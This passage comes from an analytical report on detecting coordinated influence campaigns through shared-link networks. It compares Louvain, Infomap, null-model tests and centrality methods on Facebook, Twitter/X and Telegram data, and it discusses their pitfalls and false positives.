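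Infomap has a multilevel version, which can put communities inside larger communities. Code words for the smaller communities need to be unique only within the larger one, so the resolution limit depends on the larger community's structure rather than the whole network's. Kawamoto and Rosvall show that this version finds every clique in the ring, however long the ring is. In a network of computer science co-authors, it found 29,252 communities at the finest level, compared with 16,450 for the two-level version. They caution that overcoming the resolution limit doesn't guarantee that the communities are real.

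### A walk where nothing flows

Rosvall and Bergstrom designed the method for networks that carry something, such as citations between journals. Nothing travels along the ties of a co-URL network. A tie means only that two accounts posted some of the same links, and they may never have seen each other's posts. Rosvall and Bergstrom suggest that modularity may be the better choice for networks of pairwise relationships like this.

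Their objection has less force here than it first appears, because their examples of the map equation missing a pattern depend on the direction of links, and ties in a co-URL network have no direction. In an undirected network, both scores compare divisions using each community's total strength and the weight of its ties to other communities. The random walk is another way to weigh those two quantities.

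Popular links are a more serious problem, because each one joins all its sharers into a clique. If ties are weighted only by the number of shared links, an account that posted a fringe site with 10 sharers and a newspaper with 500 has 9 ties from the fringe site and 499 from the newspaper. A random walker leaving that account follows a newspaper tie about 98% of the time.

TF-IDF weighting helps less than one might expect. Suppose ten campaign accounts have the same profile as A and B in the earlier table, with equal numbers of links to the fringe site and the newspaper, and another 200 accounts link only to the newspaper. With the weighting, each campaign account has a similarity of 1 to each of its nine partners and about 0.15 to each newspaper reader. Its ties to the newspaper readers add up to about 30 and its ties to its partners to 9, so the walker leaves the campaign on 77% of its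 steps from a campaign account.

In a network of just these 210 accounts, the description is shorter with everyone in one community (7.68 bits) than with the campaign separate (7.70), so Infomap would miss the campaign. Modularity is slightly higher with the campaign separate, so Louvain would do better, though adding unrelated accounts would reverse that once the total tie weight passed about 26,000. Removing every tie weaker than 0.2 would separate the campaign completely, and both algorithms would find it.

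### Keeping the links in the network

An investigator can avoid creating these cliques by running Infomap on the original two-sided network of accounts and links. The walker steps from an account to one of the links it posted, and from there to an account that posted the same link. A newspaper with 500 sharers adds 500 ties instead of 124,750. In the example above, the walker goes to the fringe site half the time, so it stays within the campaign on just over half of its moves from account to account. If the ties are also weighted by idf, it stays within the campaign on about 87% of those moves. The resulting communities contain links as well as accounts, so the investigator can see which websites connect the accounts in each group.

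However, the two-sided network tends to produce fewer and larger communities. *Mapping flows on hypergraphs* (Eriksson, Edler and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches on 361 researchers and their 220 publications, which correspond to accounts and links. Infomap found 69 communities at the finest level in the network of researchers alone, but only 23 in the two-sided network. Every publication has to belong to a community, so when researchers from different communities share a publication, describing the walk takes extra code words for leaving and returning. A popular news article could likewise lead Infomap to merge a small campaign into a larger community.

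Blöcker and Rosvall (2020), in *Mapping Flows on Bipartite Networks*, point out that standard Infomap ignores the fact that the walker in a two-sided network always alternates between the two kinds of node. They developed a version that can be adjusted to use more or less of this information. Across 21 networks, using more of it generally produced more and smaller communities. But they warn that a shorter description doesn't always make the network easier to understand, and they advise using only part of the information in sparse networks.

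Another option is to change how the walker chooses links. *Random walks and community detection in hypergraphs* (Carletti, 2020) describes a family of walks with one parameter that steers the walker toward smaller or larger groups. Different settings can produce different communities. Favouring links with few sharers would keep the walker closer to a campaign that promotes an obscure website, but it would not help if the campaign links only to national newspapers.

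### Fragments and equally good answers

Infomap works best when nearly all members of a community have ties to one another. *Markov dynamics as a zooming lens for multiscale community detection* (2011) attributes this to the fact that the map equation does not account for how ties are arranged inside a community. Infomap may split a sparsely connected group into several communities.

An operator with 120 accounts could arrange the posts so that each account shares links with only two others, forming a circle. Describing a random walk on this circle takes 6.91 bits per step if the campaign is treated as one community, but 4.00 if it is cut into 20 groups of six, so Infomap splits it. Maximizing modularity also splits the circle, but into about 10 to 12 larger groups. An investigator using either method could mistake one operation for many small ones.

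There are also six ways to cut the circle into groups of six, all with the same score. Accounts 1 to 6 may form a group in one run, and accounts 4 to 9 in another. Groups of five are almost as good, at 4.02 bits. Restarting the search and keeping only the best result hides this uncertainty, so investigators should compare runs, as with Louvain.

Pruning can create such chains by removing many of the ties in a denser group. It can also leave little for either algorithm to divide. The clearest example comes from *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (2025), by Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues. It is the only work using Infomap that the survey by Mannocci and colleagues cites in its discussion of community detection, compared with 17 that used Louvain, five that used Leiden and 19 that relied on connected components. Several of the same researchers wrote both the study and the survey.

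Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues ran Louvain and Infomap on data from a Russian influence campaign on Twitter and a control group of accounts that had used the same hashtags. In the link network, Louvain found 455 communities and Infomap 449. Pruning had already broken the network into 450 disconnected pieces, which is enough to explain why the counts were so similar. The researchers suggest a different reason, that state-run campaigns form dense, well-separated groups. Each of the three largest communities from each algorithm contained only campaign accounts or only control accounts, but the pruning had already removed 77% of the campaign accounts from the link network, so neither algorithm could find them there.

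### When Louvain and Infomap disagree

In the same study, Louvain found 134 communities and Infomap found 351 among 18,741 accounts that shared websites during the 2019 UK election campaign. Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues think Louvain probably merged loosely connected groups that Infomap kept apart, though they say other factors may have contributed. Infomap doesn't always produce smaller communities. When the researchers ran a version of it on links, hashtags, mentions, replies and reposts together, it put nearly all the UK accounts into a few very large groups.

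If Louvain returns one community where Infomap returns several, the investigator should check whether the smaller groups share different links. A tight group promoting its own obscure website inside a large partisan readership suggests that Louvain has merged two communities because of the resolution limit. Running Louvain again on that community alone should separate them. If the smaller groups instead form a chain, each sharing some links with the next, Infomap may have split a single group.

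If Infomap merges accounts that Louvain separates, the walker may be leaving a small group through the many weak ties that popular links create. Raising the cut-off for ties or switching to the two-sided network can test this. For the UK accounts, an investigator would have to examine the links this way before treating any of Infomap's additional communities as a lead, because the data don't identify which accounts, if any, belonged to a campaign.

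## Ordinary news sharers and Facebook page networks

Louvain and Infomap divide a link network into communities whether or not it contains a campaign. An investigator looking for LLM-run accounts therefore needs to know what communities of ordinary readers look like. Newspapers, activists and advertisers also post links in bulk, and some are hard to distinguish from a campaign.

### Readers group by outlet as well as by politics

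He, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reading Between the Tweets*, ran Louvain on tweets about the 2020 US presidential election, all posted before April 10, 2020. They kept users with more than 100 followers who had linked to at least one news article, which left 135,000 users, 41 million tweets and 996 news outlets. Users and outlets stayed together in a two-sided network, where the weight of a tie was the number of times the user had linked to the outlet. Louvain returned 42 communities, and the 20 largest produced more than 99% of the tweets. Six of them give an idea of the range:

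| Rank by size | Users | Liberal share of tweets | Most shared outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38,900 | 5% | Fox News, Breitbart, New York Post |
| 2 | 19,400 | 90% | New York Times, Washington Post, Time |
| 3 | 15,800 | 88% | The Hill, NBC News, The Guardian |
| 4 | 11,500 | 93% | Raw Story, HuffPost, AP News |
| 5 | 10,200 | 89% | Politico, Business Insider, Newsweek |
| 20 | 500 | 65% | Miami Herald, Las Vegas Review-Journal, KTLA |

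Politics explains only part of this. Most conservative users ended up in one large community, while liberal users were spread over many, whose members favoured different outlets. Local newspapers and television stations dominated some of the smallest communities. The political scores also aren't independent of the links, because the classifier used the web addresses in the tweets as well as their text.

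Some of the boundaries probably come from how the data were prepared. Politico's link shortener, politi.co, counted as a separate outlet in the network, and Louvain put it in a different community from Politico. The same happened to Reuters and reut.rs.

He and colleagues found that changing the resolution parameter barely altered the 20 largest communities. Readers of the New York Times can form a stable community without anyone organizing them, so a community that survives different settings isn't necessarily coordinated.

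The choice of how to weight ties can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Del Vicario, Gaito and colleagues (2017), in *Public discourse and news consumption on online social media*, compared five algorithms on 57 Facebook pages and 50 Twitter accounts of Italian news sources before the December 2016 constitutional referendum. They connected two news sources if the same users had liked or retweeted both, instead of using links. The algorithms were Louvain and an older method that also maximizes modularity; Infomap and another method based on random walks; and label propagation, in which each node repeatedly adopts the most common label among its neighbours.

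Del Vicario and colleagues measured agreement between algorithms with normalized mutual information, which is 1 when two divisions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On Twitter, average agreement was only 0.28 when ties were weighted by the raw number of users in common. It rose to about 0.7 under either of two weightings that accounted for the size of the two audiences. On Facebook, the weighting they chose gave 0.66.

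Even at 0.7, the algorithms disagreed systematically. On Twitter, methods based on processes such as random walks agreed well with one another but poorly with those that maximize modularity. Louvain is therefore a better check on Infomap than a second random-walk method.

### Testing shared links against chance

Two people who each post dozens of news links will have some in common by luck, and a null model can estimate how many. Pratelli, Saracco and Petrocchi apply one to link sharing in *Entropy-based detection of Twitter echo chambers*. Their data consist of 1.87 million Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccination from September 2021. About 33,000 of the 136,000 users had posted links. The method has five steps:

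1. Record whether each account shared each link, ignoring repeats. This gives the number of different links per account and the number of sharers per link.
2. Build the most random model that keeps all of these numbers the same on average. In this model, account i shares link a with probability p_ia = x_i y_a / (1 + x_i y_a), where x_i is larger for more active accounts and y_a for more popular links.
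3. Count the links that two accounts, i and j, have in common. In the model, both share link a with probability p_ia p_ja. Combining these probabilities over all links gives the pair's p-value, the chance of having at least that many links in common.
4. Correct for the number of pairs tested. Sort the n p-values from smallest to largest, find the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × r/n, where r is its position in the list, and keep every pair up to that point.
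5. Join only the pairs that remain, and run Louvain on the result with the accounts in many different orders, keeping the division with the highest modularity.

The fourth step does most of the filtering. With 33,000 accounts there are about 550 million pairs, so a plain 5% test could let through more than 27 million by chance. Suppose two accounts have posted six links each and, under the model, would have 0.004 links in common on average. The chance that they have at least three in common is about 1 in 90 million, and the chance of at least four is about 1 in 90 billion. If no other pair passed, the p-value would have to be below 1 in 11 billion, so the two accounts would need four links in common. If 10,000 other pairs passed, three would be enough.

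Only 566 accounts, or 1.7% of those that had posted links, had significant overlap with any other account. They had posted 67.7 links each on average, compared with 5.9 for the rest. The other 98% may not have chosen their links at random, because an account that posted a single link can have at most one in common with any other, which is almost never enough to pass the test. Pratelli and colleagues acknowledge that the test is strict, but argue that nothing else would remove the noise.

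The test also ignores how rare the links are. Two accounts that posted the same three articles from an obscure website get the same p-value as an equally active pair that posted the same three articles from a national newspaper. Silva and colleagues avoid this by applying their null model to the TF-IDF similarity of two accounts instead of the number of links they have in common. In hashtag data from a Cuban influence campaign, they found two pairs of accounts with comparable similarity but different levels of activity. Based on the p-values, only the less active pair was likely coordinated, because busy accounts look alike even by chance.

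All but one of the 566 accounts that passed the Italian test belonged to the same right-wing community, which Pratelli and colleagues had identified from retweets. In one group they examined closely, the main themes of the shared articles were all opposed to vaccination or government restrictions. Nearly two years later, its most-followed members were mostly still posting against vaccines or promoting other conspiracy theories. Pratelli and colleagues describe such groups as echo chambers, which may well be right, but the test can't distinguish committed readers from hired promoters.

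When the researchers applied the same test to links instead of accounts, they found 15 groups of articles that the same people tended to share. Four of these groups each contained articles from only one outlet. In one of the four, 584 accounts had shared 58 articles. A campaign promoting its own website could produce the same pattern.

Removing chance overlap can still make Louvain's results easier to interpret. Pratelli and colleagues also built a network of verified Twitter accounts, linking those retweeted by the same users. Louvain's communities matched Italy's political alliances well when the network included only significant ties. When it included all ties, Louvain mixed the Five Star Movement with the centre-left and split the Italia Viva party in two.

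### Facebook pages that post the same link within seconds

On Facebook, one person or company can run dozens of pages, which means many networks there are organized from the start. Giglietto, Righetti and colleagues, in *It Takes a Village to Manipulate the Media* (2020), looked for these networks by finding pages that repeatedly posted the same news at almost the same time. They collected 84,815 political news stories from the six months before Italy's 2018 general election and 164,760 from the same period before the 2019 European election. They then used CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for tracking public posts, to find which pages, groups and public profiles had shared each story within a week of publication. They found 6,217 such pages, groups and profiles in the first dataset and 8,148 in the second.

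To set the time window, Giglietto and colleagues took the 10% of stories with the shortest gap between the first and second share, and used the median time these stories took to reach half their total shares. They kept only pages and groups that had posted the same stories within that window more than four times in 2018, or more than three times in 2019. This left 24 networks with 82 members in 2018 and 92 networks with 606 members in 2019. Of the 116 networks, 73 had only two members.

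The members were much more likely than other pages to appear on a list of 87 problematic Italian pages compiled by Avaaz, an advocacy organization. In 2018, 11% of the members were on the list, compared with 1% of other pages. In 2019, the figures were 6.8% and 0.3%. Fast, repeated link sharing is therefore a useful clue, although roughly nine in ten of the pages flagged this way were not on the list.

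The connection between coordinated pages and unreliable websites depends more on how one measures it. According to Giglietto's summary of the published version of *It takes a village to manipulate the media*, coordinated pages shared such sites 1.8 times as often as other pages in 2018 and 2.2 times as often in 2019. An earlier manuscript, which used a shorter list of sites and compared individual shares, found a large gap in 2018 (39% against 5%) and almost none in 2019 (4.9% against 4.5%).

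Many of the networks disguised their interest in politics. In 2019, 19% consisted entirely of pages presented as entertainment, gossip or other non-political topics, and another 64% included some such pages. The fewer openly political pages a network had, the more its links were concentrated on a handful of websites. Giglietto and colleagues think the disguised networks were run mostly to make money, while the openly political ones shared any outlet that supported their views. If the same holds elsewhere, disguised promoters may be easier to find through links than open activists, because they repeatedly link to the same few sites.

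Operators can easily stagger their posts to evade a time window, so *Coordinated link sharing on Facebook* instead looks for highly regular statistical patterns in how quickly and how often pages share links. An operator would have to disguise a long-term habit, which is harder than delaying a few posts. The researchers tested the approach on 11.2 million link posts from 16,169 of the most popular English-language pages that had mentioned at least one of eight leading US politicians. These pages produced more than 91% of user engagement in that category, but the sample leaves out the small pages where a new campaign would probably begin.

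### What large-scale monitoring found

The largest effort to track coordinated links on Facebook was part of vera.ai, a European research project on disinformation. *Coordinated sharing behaviour detection and disinformation campaign modelling methods* (Giglietto, Marino and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which started with 1,225 pages and groups that had each shared at least four links rated false by Meta's fact-checking partners. Every six hours, it collected up to 100 of their posts that were attracting unusual engagement, extracted the links, and searched for other accounts that had posted them at almost the same time. It added the accounts it found to the list for the next round. Between October 2023 and August 2024, the system identified 10,681 coordinated links and 2,126 new accounts.

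A broader analysis mapped 14,832 accounts in 207 communities, which the researchers sorted with the help of AI-generated labels. Political networks had 62% of the accounts, marketplaces and other commercial networks 23%, entertainment and religious networks 9%, and online gambling 6%. The gambling accounts belonged to five communities.

Giglietto, Marino and colleagues say the map revealed influence operations, but the evidence doesn't establish this for many of the communities. The largest had 1,842 accounts that supported Andrés Manuel López Obrador, then Mexico's president, and his party. Another, with 1,133 accounts, contained Brazilian groups on both sides of the contest between Jair Bolsonaro and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. A closer study found that opponents were posting in each other's groups. Anyone who belongs to several groups can post the same article in all of them within a minute,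 so a tie between two groups may come from one enthusiastic member rather than cooperation between the people who run them.

Rogers and Righetti (2025), in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook*, looked more closely at who was behind such networks. Using data from the same kind of monitoring, they kept only accounts that had shared at least 23 links within 60 seconds of each other, a cut-off that 99% of the accounts did not meet. This left 59 pages and 684 groups, with 6,200 links and 16,670 ties between them. Louvain divided them into 19 communities, and the researchers then examined the accounts and what they shared.

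They call only one of the 19 an influence operation. It was a set of anonymous Czech pages that all promoted a source classified as disinformation. The others were mostly media groups sharing their own stories, supporters or critics of politicians sharing memes, advertising networks promoting gambling or scams, and large public groups that outsiders had hijacked to post advertisements.

The influence operation and the media groups had the same pattern of ties, in which all members shared nearly everything. Rogers and Righetti concluded that they could not tell authentic from inauthentic coordination without looking at the actors. They noticed that the communities differed mainly in how much they disclosed:

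- The Czech pages concealed who ran them.
- Pages that promoted the Daily Wire, a conservative US media company, had names that suggested grassroots groups and did not disclose their connection to it.
- López Obrador's supporters identified themselves and openly backed his cause. They also shared links less uniformly, which made their activity look more spontaneous.

Rogers and Righetti put one in 19 communities, or about 5%, in that category. The proportion is higher if one also counts businesses that hide behind apparently independent pages. But the monitoring started from accounts that repeatedly shared false stories, so a search of ordinary Facebook pages would probably find fewer influence operations.

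### Can better filters exclude shared taste and open organization?

Critics can reasonably object that link communities mostly reflect what people like to read, as with Pratelli and colleagues' anti-vaccine readers, or whom they openly work with, as with Rogers and Righetti's media groups. *The spread of pro- and anti-vaccine views by coordinated communities on facebook* (2025) compared 3.47 million British and American posts and also found openly beneficial coordination. Pro-vaccine networks amplified institutional sources, while anti-vaccine networks spread more false or unverifiable content.

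Defenders of link analysis can reply that giving rare links more weight, testing the overlap against a null model and counting only links shared within a short time each rule out some innocent explanations. Accounts that pass all three filters are much more suspicious than accounts that only share a Louvain community.

The filters can interfere with each other, though. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) compares several ways to randomize posting times. One moves each post to another hour when the account is usually active. This makes people who react to the same new article look synchronized, because the null model doesn't include the rush of interest after publication. Another draws an account's posting times for a link from the times when all accounts posted it. A burst of interest in breaking news then counts as normal, so ordinary sharers aren't flagged. But if only campaign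 accounts share a link, for example to an obscure website, the method can miss their synchrony because their own posting times define what is normal.

Pages that are openly run together are harder to filter out. When a publisher's pages all post its latest article within seconds, they share links that few others share, at nearly the same time, and far more often than chance would predict. *Information disorders on Italian Facebook during COVID-19 infodemic* (2020) found many small, isolated clusters in its network of accounts and links. Often a single account in such a cluster shared many links that nobody outside the cluster shared. Manual checks showed that the cause was frequently a website running one or more Facebook pages to promote its own articles. Stricter thresholds would keep these clusters and discard ordinary readers, so they could increase the proportion of publishers among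 the accounts flagged as suspicious.

Evidence that accounts use AI doesn't show that they are part of an influence operation. Giglietto, Marino and colleagues report that gambling networks used AI-generated images alongside fabricated receipts for winnings, so an investigator who finds AI-generated material in a link community may have found an advertiser.

Nobody knows how often these methods flag innocent accounts on Facebook, because the datasets don't include a complete list of accounts that belonged to influence operations. CrowdTangle also omitted pages that Facebook had removed, so some of the clearest cases were missing from the Italian data.

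Meta closed CrowdTangle on August 14, 2024, which ended the vera.ai monitoring. CrowdTangle's replacement, the Meta Content Library, did not offer the automatic monitoring that the vera.ai system relied on, and fact-checkers could not open the original posts from its records. As a result, researchers have been much less able to measure how ordinary link sharing on Facebook has changed as more people and businesses use language models to write their posts.

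## State-run Twitter campaigns and the 2024 US election

Researchers have a list of the accounts involved in some Twitter campaigns, which they don't have for the Facebook networks. Twitter (now X) released the posting histories of accounts it had removed between 2018 and 2021 for taking part in influence campaigns, most of them attributed to governments. Researchers can compare these accounts with organic ones to measure how many campaign accounts they correctly identify using a link network and how many organic accounts they flag by mistake.

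### A baseline from before ChatGPT

*Unmasking the Web of Deceit* compares link sharing with four other signals, using 49 million tweets from campaigns linked to China, Cuba, Iran, Russia, Venezuela, and Egypt and the United Arab Emirates (counted together). The accounts were active between 2010 and 2020, so the results show how well these methods detect accounts run by people or older automation, not by LLMs.

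The researchers built five networks, each with its own reason for joining two accounts:

- **Co-retweet:** they reposted the same tweets.
- **Co-URL:** they posted the same links.
- **Hashtag sequence:** they used the same hashtags in the same order.
- **Fast retweet:** they reposted the same users very soon after those users posted.
- **Text similarity:** they wrote tweets with similar meanings.

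To measure text similarity, a language model converted each tweet into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two accounts were connected if at least one tweet from each had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the other. The other networks used TF-IDF weights.

The researchers first tried keeping only the strongest ties and flagging every account that still had one. With cut-offs from earlier studies, this barely worked. The co-URL network had a ROC-AUC of 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing, and text similarity had 0.47. When the researchers used the labels to pick better cut-offs, the scores rose to 0.72 and 0.52. For the co-URL network, the best cut-off kept the strongest 20% of ties, compared with 0.5% in earlier studies.

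### Ranking accounts by centrality

The researchers then ranked accounts by eigenvector centrality, which favours accounts that resemble many well-connected partners, and removed those with low scores. The score of account i is

x_i = (1/λ) Σ A_ij x_j,

where A_ij is the weight of the tie between i and j, and λ is a constant for the whole network. To calculate the scores, a computer can give every account a score of 1, replace each score with the weighted sum of its neighbours' scores, rescale them all, and repeat until they settle.

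Compared with cutting weak ties, removing accounts with low centrality raised precision by 0.42 on average, with similar recall. The ROC-AUC scores were:

| Campaigns | Co-URL | Co-retweet | Text similarity | Hashtag sequence | Fast retweet | All five fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Cuba | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Egypt and UAE | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
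| Iran | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Russia | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Venezuela | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

Shared links were among the best signals for detecting these campaigns, but they worked much better for Russia and Venezuela than for Iran. Text similarity also did well on average, but the operators of these campaigns had no LLM to vary the wording.

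The Cuban figures may be unreliable. The co-URL network contained only 44% of the Cuban campaign accounts, and the researchers gave absent accounts a score of 0. Even if every account in the network had been ranked perfectly, the ROC-AUC could be at most 0.72, which is below the reported 0.84. Either the 44% or the 0.84 is wrong, or they describe different sets of accounts. The Cuban score for text similarity has the same problem.

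The study also reports much weaker results from a different method, called a multiscale or backbone filter, which keeps a tie only if it is unusually strong compared with the same account's other ties. With this filter, the co-URL network has a recall of 0.29, a precision of 0.66 and a ROC-AUC of 0.62, while text similarity scores zero on every measure. These figures don't measure how well centrality works. The zeros also aren't good evidence against text similarity. A ROC-AUC of 0 would mean that every campaign account ranked below every organic one, so the filter more likely left no text ties to score.

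### Combining the five networks

Each signal tends to find different accounts, because members of a campaign don't all do the same job. The researchers therefore built a fused network, which joins two accounts if they are tied in any of the five networks. It contained 84% to 97% of the campaign accounts, compared with 44% to 94% for the co-URL network.

Fusing the networks made the results more consistent, but the average ROC-AUC was only slightly higher than for links alone. For Egypt and the UAE, the fused network did worse than four of the five separate networks. The best version also ignored tie weights, so a pair of accounts that shared one popular link could count as much as a pair that shared 50 obscure ones.

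Because labels were available, the researchers could also train a classifier to recognize campaign accounts. They used random walks through the fused network to describe each account's position as 128 numbers, and trained the classifier on those. Its precision was 0.96 and its ROC-AUC 0.94, but the training and test accounts came from the same campaigns, which makes the task easier than finding a new campaign. In a harder test, the researchers trained the classifier on past years and had it predict which accounts would join campaigns later. Precision was nearly perfect, but this still requires labelled examples from earlier campaigns.

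### How far to trust the labels

All these scores depend on Twitter having identified the right accounts, and Twitter never fully explained how it identified them. *Information Operations in Turkey* (2021) notes that nobody can be certain of the origins and intentions of the accounts in the archive, and that Twitter acknowledged this. Because of this uncertainty, researchers had to withhold the usernames of accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers.

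The organic accounts are a bigger problem. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024) compares 26 campaigns with 303,000 organic accounts that used a campaign's hashtags on the same dates as the campaign. The data include at most 100 posts from each organic account, but every post from each campaign account since it was created, even if an operator hijacked the account years later.

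In the Cuban data, campaign accounts have about 9,500 posts each and organic accounts about 45. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* used the same Cuban accounts. Silva and colleagues showed with a null model that very active accounts look alike by chance, so some of the apparent success at detecting coordination may come from the campaign accounts having far more posts. Seckin and colleagues suggest comparing accounts that were active over the same period, which would remove part of the difference in volume.

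The organic group may also contain undiscovered campaigns. If a campaign used the hashtag #crypto, the comparison accounts could include a spammer's network promoting cryptocurrency. Detecting that network would count as a false alarm.

Precision also depends heavily on how many organic accounts the researchers collected. After filtering, one dataset in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) has 224 campaign accounts from Egypt and the UAE and 242 organic ones. Another has 20 Russian campaign accounts and 25,550 organic ones. A detector that found half of the campaign accounts and wrongly flagged 1% of the organic ones would have a precision of 98% on the first dataset and 4% on the second. On the open platform, organic accounts outnumber campaign accounts by even more.

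The boundaries between campaigns are uncertain too. Pote and colleagues examined the apps that campaign accounts used to post and found 48 named "erased" followed by a number. Accounts in 12 separate campaigns had used them, often at the same time. Pote and colleagues think the apps probably belonged to a service that different operators rented, though they couldn't confirm it. Ties between two countries' campaigns could therefore come from a shared supplier.

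Adding app data to a detector improved it modestly but consistently. X has since removed this information and no longer offers the campaign archive. The public labels therefore end before LLMs became widely available, so researchers studying the 2024 US election had to judge for themselves which accounts belonged to a campaign.

### Thirty-four accounts and six mock news sites

Minici and colleagues applied the centrality method to the link network they built from election posts on X in May 2024. The network had about 7,000 ties between roughly 2,000 accounts. They kept accounts above the 99th percentile of centrality, which left 34.

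A percentile cut always returns some accounts, so the evidence of coordination has to come from the accounts themselves. Of these 34, fifteen had the same sentence in their profiles, with the same misspelling of "click". Many had nearly identical pictures and descriptions. The accounts promoted a YouTube channel and six mock news sites, four of which had identical content and displayed the channel's logo. Together these details make common control much more likely than shared taste.

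The campaign's links included 9,236 to newsartificial.com and 4,489 to patriotvoice.site. Ordinary readers had little reason to know either site, so the campaign stood out. In the network, its accounts formed a dense group with no ties to the others. Centrality drew the researchers' attention to this group, but Louvain, Infomap or a simple search for connected components would probably have put the accounts together as well.

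Minici and colleagues then looked for accounts that closely resembled the 34 and found five more in June and one in July. By July 1, more than 500 accounts had linked to the mock sites. The researchers see this as evidence that the campaign was reaching other users, but some of the 500 may have been campaign accounts that the strict cut-off missed. In *Researchers uncover an information operation threatening the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, an article published by the researchers' university, Lee (2024) likewise describes the findings as probably a small sample of the coordinated activity online.

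X had suspended eight of the 34 accounts by October 25, 2024. This is weak confirmation, since X may have acted for other reasons and may have missed the rest. Minici and colleagues cite an earlier precision of over 99% for their method, but that figure came from labelled Twitter campaigns and used a fixed centrality cutoff of 0.01 rather than a percentile cutoff.

There is little evidence that an LLM ran these accounts. Four of them posted images that two reviewers judged to be AI-generated, but the images don't show who or what wrote the accounts' text.

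### Telegram, X and Facebook together

Several of the same researchers extended the search to three platforms in *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*. They collected posts from May and June 2024 by 178,379 accounts on X, 15,537 Telegram channels and 6,137 Facebook pages and groups. Links are useful here because the same address can appear on all three, whereas a long Telegram message is hard to compare with a short post on X.

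To choose cut-offs without labels, the researchers used density, the share of possible ties that actually exist. If ten accounts have 36 of the 45 possible ties, the density is 0.8. The method has four steps:

1. Pick one cut-off for the strength of ties and another for the centrality of accounts.
2. Remove everything below them and calculate the density of each connected group that remains.
3. Record the lowest of these densities.
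4. Repeat for many combinations of cut-offs and choose one where the lowest density jumps.

On Telegram, the lowest density rose from 0.18 to 0.87 when the researchers kept only the top 1% of both ties and accounts. On Facebook, they chose much looser cut-offs, around the middle of each range.

This makes the choice less arbitrary, but a dense group isn't necessarily a campaign. Accounts that share one popular article can form a group with a density of 1. The researchers removed the most widely shared links and required at least ten different links per account, but enthusiastic readers of one outlet can still pass both filters.

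That may have happened on X. The method flagged 19 accounts that had posted 880 links to Fox News in two months, or about 46 each. They linked to their next most shared website 13 times. Many of their profiles expressed conservative and religious views, as one would expect of ordinary Fox News readers too. The researchers classify these accounts as coordinated, but the evidence is far weaker than for the 34 accounts promoting mock news sites. None of those sites is among the 19 accounts' five most shared, even though a site needed only two shares to rank fifth. The two studies therefore seem to have flagged different accounts on X, despite using closely related methods and data from overlapping periods.

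On Telegram, the method flagged 33 channels. They linked most often to Ruptly, a Russian state-controlled video service (2,117 links), and its parent outlet RT (1,941). When the researchers also included ties between platforms, the flagged accounts made up about 1% of the Telegram channels but posted nearly half of the links to Russian state-affiliated media. None appeared to belong to a media organization. The researchers describe this as potential foreign interference. A few channels clearly did much of the promotion, but people who like RT can link to it without working for Russia. Showing that these channels worked for Russia would take evidence about who ran them.

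On Facebook, the flagged pages mostly promoted the website of a named activist who openly campaigned for Trump. A separate search for accounts that posted similar text flagged 16 pages, all connected to The Young Turks, a left-leaning media network. Both searches showed what Rogers and Righetti had already found, that openly run pages can look as coordinated as hidden ones.

The text search and the link search flagged almost entirely different accounts, with an overlap of 1.3% on Telegram, 0.5% on X and zero on Facebook. The researchers then used a classifier to estimate how much of the flagged accounts' text was AI-generated. Flagged accounts used more AI-generated text than organic accounts on Telegram, less on Facebook and about the same amount on X. These comparisons are rough because the classifier missed between a third and a half of AI-generated texts in tests, but they give no reason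 to assume that accounts flagged as coordinated are more likely to use AI.

On the 26 labelled campaigns, the link method had a precision above 0.9 but a recall of only about 0.1. It is therefore better suited to finding a few strong leads than to estimating how many campaign accounts exist.

### Websites in English and Spanish

Yi (2025), in *Unveiling Behavioral Differences in Bilingual Information Operations*, compared accounts by the websites they shared instead of exact addresses because few accounts had posted the same addresses. The data were 588,839 election tweets in each language. Yi removed general-purpose sites such as X and YouTube, excluded users who had shared fewer than three websites, and kept only ties with a similarity above 0.6.

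| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 922 | 944 |
| Ties | 3,254 | 9,625 |
| Louvain communities | 95 | 79 |
| Modularity | 0.827 | 0.375 |

English-speaking accounts appear to divide into much clearer groups than those in the Spanish network, but they have just over a third as many ties per account, and sparse networks can have higher modularity by chance. Without scores from comparable random networks, we can't tell how much of the difference is real.

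Yi used the Louvain communities to describe the networks but didn't treat any of them as a campaign. Yi then combined websites, hashtags and text into a fused network and selected the most central accounts, 72 in English and 61 in Spanish. Yi had no labels to check them against, and some of the selections look doubtful. The Spanish accounts' favourite websites included CNN and the news agency EFE, and their most common hashtag was the Spanish for "breaking news", so many may have been news accounts. The English accounts' two favourite sites were Breitbart and Raw Story, which are on opposite sides of US politics, so the selected accounts probably weren't all working for one campaign.

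Yi also measured whether the communities in the fused networks had distinct topics. None of the networks scored well, and removing weak ties or less central accounts generally lowered the scores, especially in English. This pruning can raise precision on labelled campaigns while damaging the communities an investigator wants to examine.

### What centrality and communities each miss

These teams wanted a list of suspicious accounts. Louvain and Infomap assign accounts to groups but don't identify which groups are suspicious. Centrality gives each account a score that researchers can compare with a cut-off or a label.

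However, the dominant dense group gets the highest scores, and it may consist of ordinary readers. Suppose a network contains 20 campaign accounts with a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and 200 people with a similarity of 1 because they link only to the same newspaper. Each campaign account has a similarity of 0.03 to each newspaper reader. The campaign accounts' centrality scores settle at only about 3% of the readers' scores, so a cut-off would keep the readers and discard the campaign. If the calculation ignores tie weights, all 220 accounts get the same score.

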